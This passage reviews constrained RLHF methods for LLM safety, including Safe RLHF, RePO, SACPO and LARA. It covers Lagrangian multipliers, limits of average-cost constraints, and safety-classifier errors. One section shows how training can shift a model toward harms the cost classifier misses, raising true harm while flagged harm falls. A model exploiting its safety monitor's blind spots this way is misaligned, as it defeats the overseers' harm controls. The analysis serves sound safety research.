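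In the two-response example without a KL penalty, an ordinary Lagrangian at λ = 1.1 leads the model to always answer B. The rectified penalty applies only when the probability of A exceeds the 30% limit. Above that limit, each extra percentage point adds more penalty than reward, so the optimum is to answer A exactly 30% of the time. More generally, when the duality gap is zero, any λ above the optimal multiplier gives an optimum that satisfies the constraint. This remains true with a KL penalty in the objective.

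The paper's theorem covers the exact optimum without a KL term, although training includes one. According to the theorem, if rewards are at most R_max in absolute value, a penalty of λ ≥ R_max/ε keeps the excess cost below ε. This constant is too small when rewards can be negative. Suppose response A earns 1 and exceeds the cost limit by 0.15, while response B earns −1 and is exactly at the limit. With R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, λ = 10 meets the theorem's condition. Always answering A then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than B's −1, so the optimum exceeds the limit by 0.15, more than ε. Replacing R_max with 2R_max corrects the result.

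Pandit and colleagues also claim too much when they say that Lagrangian methods can't match their guarantee, at least when there is a KL penalty. In that case, the exact optimum at the right multiplier satisfies the constraint, and several methods have last-iterate guarantees. The constraint that Pandit and colleagues use is still an average over prompts and responses.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, counting ties as half a win, their model had a harmlessness win rate of 59.5% and a helpfulness win rate of 54.4% against Safe RLHF. Against two variants of SACPO, which applies DPO for helpfulness and safety in sequence, its harmlessness win rates were 51.9% and 51.3%, and its helpfulness win rates were 60.0% and 57.4%. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, their model gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22. However, the cost model that judged these responses was also used to train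 their model.

### Choosing the multiplier at inference time

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dual function without changing the model's weights. Its method, LARA, estimates λ from scored samples and uses r − λc to choose among responses. It works with best-of-n sampling and with decoders that adjust each token's probability.

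The theorem bounds only the error in λ, and the bound grows exponentially in 1/β. If rewards, costs and the largest allowed λ are all at most 1 and β = 1, reducing one term in the bound to 0.1 takes about 240 million responses per prompt. At β = 0.1, the same reduction takes about 10⁷¹. A small sample may work well in practice, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

Chittepu and colleagues say that the calibrated multiplier corresponds directly to the constrained optimum when used with best-of-n. The match isn't exact, because best-of-n and the tilted policy are different distributions. In the earlier two-response example, with a 50/50 reference policy and β = 0.1 but a cost limit of 0.7, the correct multiplier for the tilted optimum is 0.915, so A still has the higher combined score. Best-of-8 then answers A unless all eight samples are B, which gives a cost of 0.996.

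The mismatch was small in their experiments with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. On prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of labeled harmful and harmless answers, the estimated λ was close to the smallest value that met the cost limit. Llama's answers were much less harmful at λ = 0.6 than at λ = 0 when rated by separate judge models from the Safe RLHF project, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings showed little difference. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency not to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other judges. Another possible explanation is that the cost models measure harm similarly to one another but differently from GPT-4o-mini. Safe RLHF had the best overall trade-off by both sets of ratings.

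*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) recomputes the multipliers at every token, using a quadratic approximation to the dual. Its first theorem, which assumes the optimal multipliers are known, bounds a gap in the Lagrangian, which combines reward and constraints into one number. A response that meets the threshold may still be harmful. In a preliminary test with the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, GPT-4 judged just over 90% of responses above the proposed safety score harmless.

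### From average cost to harmful-output rate

Suppose 90% of outputs have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 9. The average cost is zero, so the model meets a limit of zero even though 10% of its outputs are harmful. If the costs are accurate log-odds of an unsafe label, labelers would also reject 27% of the outputs with a cost of −1, bringing the overall rate of unsafe labels to 34%.

Dai and colleagues suggest controlling the probability of harm by making the average limit stricter. If no cost is below −m and every harmful output costs at least h, an average cost of at most −a guarantees only that

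harmful-output rate ≤ (m − a)/(m + h).

With m = 20 and h = 1, an average cost of zero permits a rate of 95%. To guarantee a rate of at most 1%, the average cost would have to be below −19.79, so nearly every output would need the lowest possible cost.

Peng and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation" and measured it in trained models. The cost model scored responses to the Safe RLHF test prompts, while GPT-4 judged responses mainly to other safety prompts:

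| Starting model and method | Average cost | Unsafe, cost model | Unsafe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, no safety training | 6.24 | 56% | 76% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9% | 49% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 19% | 41% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 4% | 28% |
| Llama3.2-3B, fine-tuned only | 7.51 | 58% | 78% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23% | 54% |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 46% | 75% |
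| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 9% | 31% |

When Llama3.2-3B was trained with Safe RLHF, its average cost was far below the limit of zero, yet the same cost model classified almost a quarter of its responses as unsafe. RePO, which Peng and colleagues propose, replaces the cost c with max(c, 0), so very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. In the 90/10 example, this raises the average cost from zero to 0.9.

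Low costs on some prompts can also offset high costs on others. If 99% of prompts are harmless and their answers have a cost of −10, a model can give an answer with a cost of 20 to every dangerous prompt and still average −9.7. The average depends on the mix of prompts, which Dai and colleagues changed between training rounds by adding successful attacks on the model. A separate limit for dangerous prompts prevents harmless ones from offsetting them, but low-cost responses within that group can still offset high-cost ones.

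A cost of 0 for harmless outputs and 1 for harmful ones solves the first problem, because its expectation is the harmful-output rate. If the cost is instead a classifier's score between 0 and 1, its average equals that rate only if the classifier's errors average to zero over the trained model's outputs. An average score of 0.1 is possible even when almost 20% of outputs score above 0.5. Even a 0-or-1 cost that labels every output correctly is averaged over prompts, so a limit of 1% permits a model to answer harmfully every time on 1% of prompts.

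### When the cost model is wrong

Pandit and colleagues argue that comparisons can distort a cost model even when the safety labels are correct. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so pressure to rank one safe response as more harmful than another can push the lower-ranked response's cost above zero. If the rankings agree with the labels and costs can be arbitrarily large, however, a model can fit both by giving every safe response a negative cost. The conflict arises when the model has a limited range, training stops early, or the data are inconsistent.

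A classifier trained on 2,500 labeled prompt-response pairs marked 786 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model as safe, and human reviewers agreed on 714 of these. The older Safe RLHF cost model marked only 94 of the same responses as safe, and the reviewers agreed on 86. Most of the older model's errors were therefore false alarms, often triggered by words such as "dangerous" in harmless answers.

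When a safety classifier raises false alarms, the model becomes less helpful, and when it misses harmful responses, the bound on the harmful-output rate no longer holds. On 1,000 responses from Pandit and colleagues' model, the new classifier marked 898 as safe, but the reviewers found 56 of those unsafe. The harmful-output rate was 10.2% based on the classifier's labels. Based on the reviewers' judgments, it could be from 5.6% to 15.8%, depending on how many of the 102 flagged responses were harmful.

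Training can also shift a model toward harms that a classifier misses. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are harms that the classifier flags and 0.01% are harms that it misses, so the classifier catches 99% of harms. Harmful responses have a reward of 1, harmless ones have a reward of 0.5, and β = 0.1. A developer sets λ so that the exact optimum has a flagged rate of 0.1%. Relative to harmless responses, missed harms become about 148 times as likely as they were under the reference policy. The flagged rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the total rate of harmful responses rises from 1.01% to 1.58%.

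Collecting new human labels on the trained model's outputs would reveal this change. A coin-flip bound based on KL divergence doesn't rely on the classifier during training, but it still requires a reliable estimate of the reference policy's harm rate.

### High-confidence limits and tail risk

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its cost limit. The paper uses the Seldonian framework, a method for guaranteeing that a constraint holds with a chosen probability. To illustrate how much data this might take, suppose one fixed model is tested on 3,000 independent prompts, with costs between −20 and 20. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average cost below −0.9 shows with 95% confidence that the expected cost is below zero. The model could still produce harmful outputs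 10% of the time, because the test concerns only the expected cost.

RePO's target is stricter, since an average max(c, 0) of zero would mean no harmful outputs at all. A KL-penalized optimum with a finite λ can't meet that target if the reference policy sometimes produces harm. Slater's condition also fails, because max(c, 0) is never negative. Peng and colleagues therefore use a multiplier that only increases, up to a fixed maximum. If the average is small but positive, many outputs could still have costs just above zero.

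Changing the cost to max(c + 1, 0) closes this gap. The new cost is at least 1 for every harmful output, so limiting its average to 0.01 limits the harmful-output rate to 1%, if the cost model is correct. Because the constraint is still on an expected cost, developers can use the same dual methods. However, the new cost also penalizes safe responses with original costs between −1 and 0, so it may reduce helpfulness more than necessary.

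A more general approach limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst outputs. If the worst 1% of outputs have an average cost of at most zero, fewer than 1% of all outputs can be harmful (have a cost above zero). In the 90/10 example, the worst 10% have an average cost of 9, so the model fails a limit of zero on that average.

Chittepu and colleagues describe another recent method, which uses stochastic dominance to constrain the whole distribution of costs. In its simplest form, dominance requires that the trained model exceed any given cost level no more often than a comparison model does. This prevents an improvement on ordinary responses from hiding an increase in high-cost ones. The guarantee is relative to the comparison model, so with Alpaca-7B as the comparison, it would permit the 56% unsafe rate that Peng and colleagues measured before safety training.
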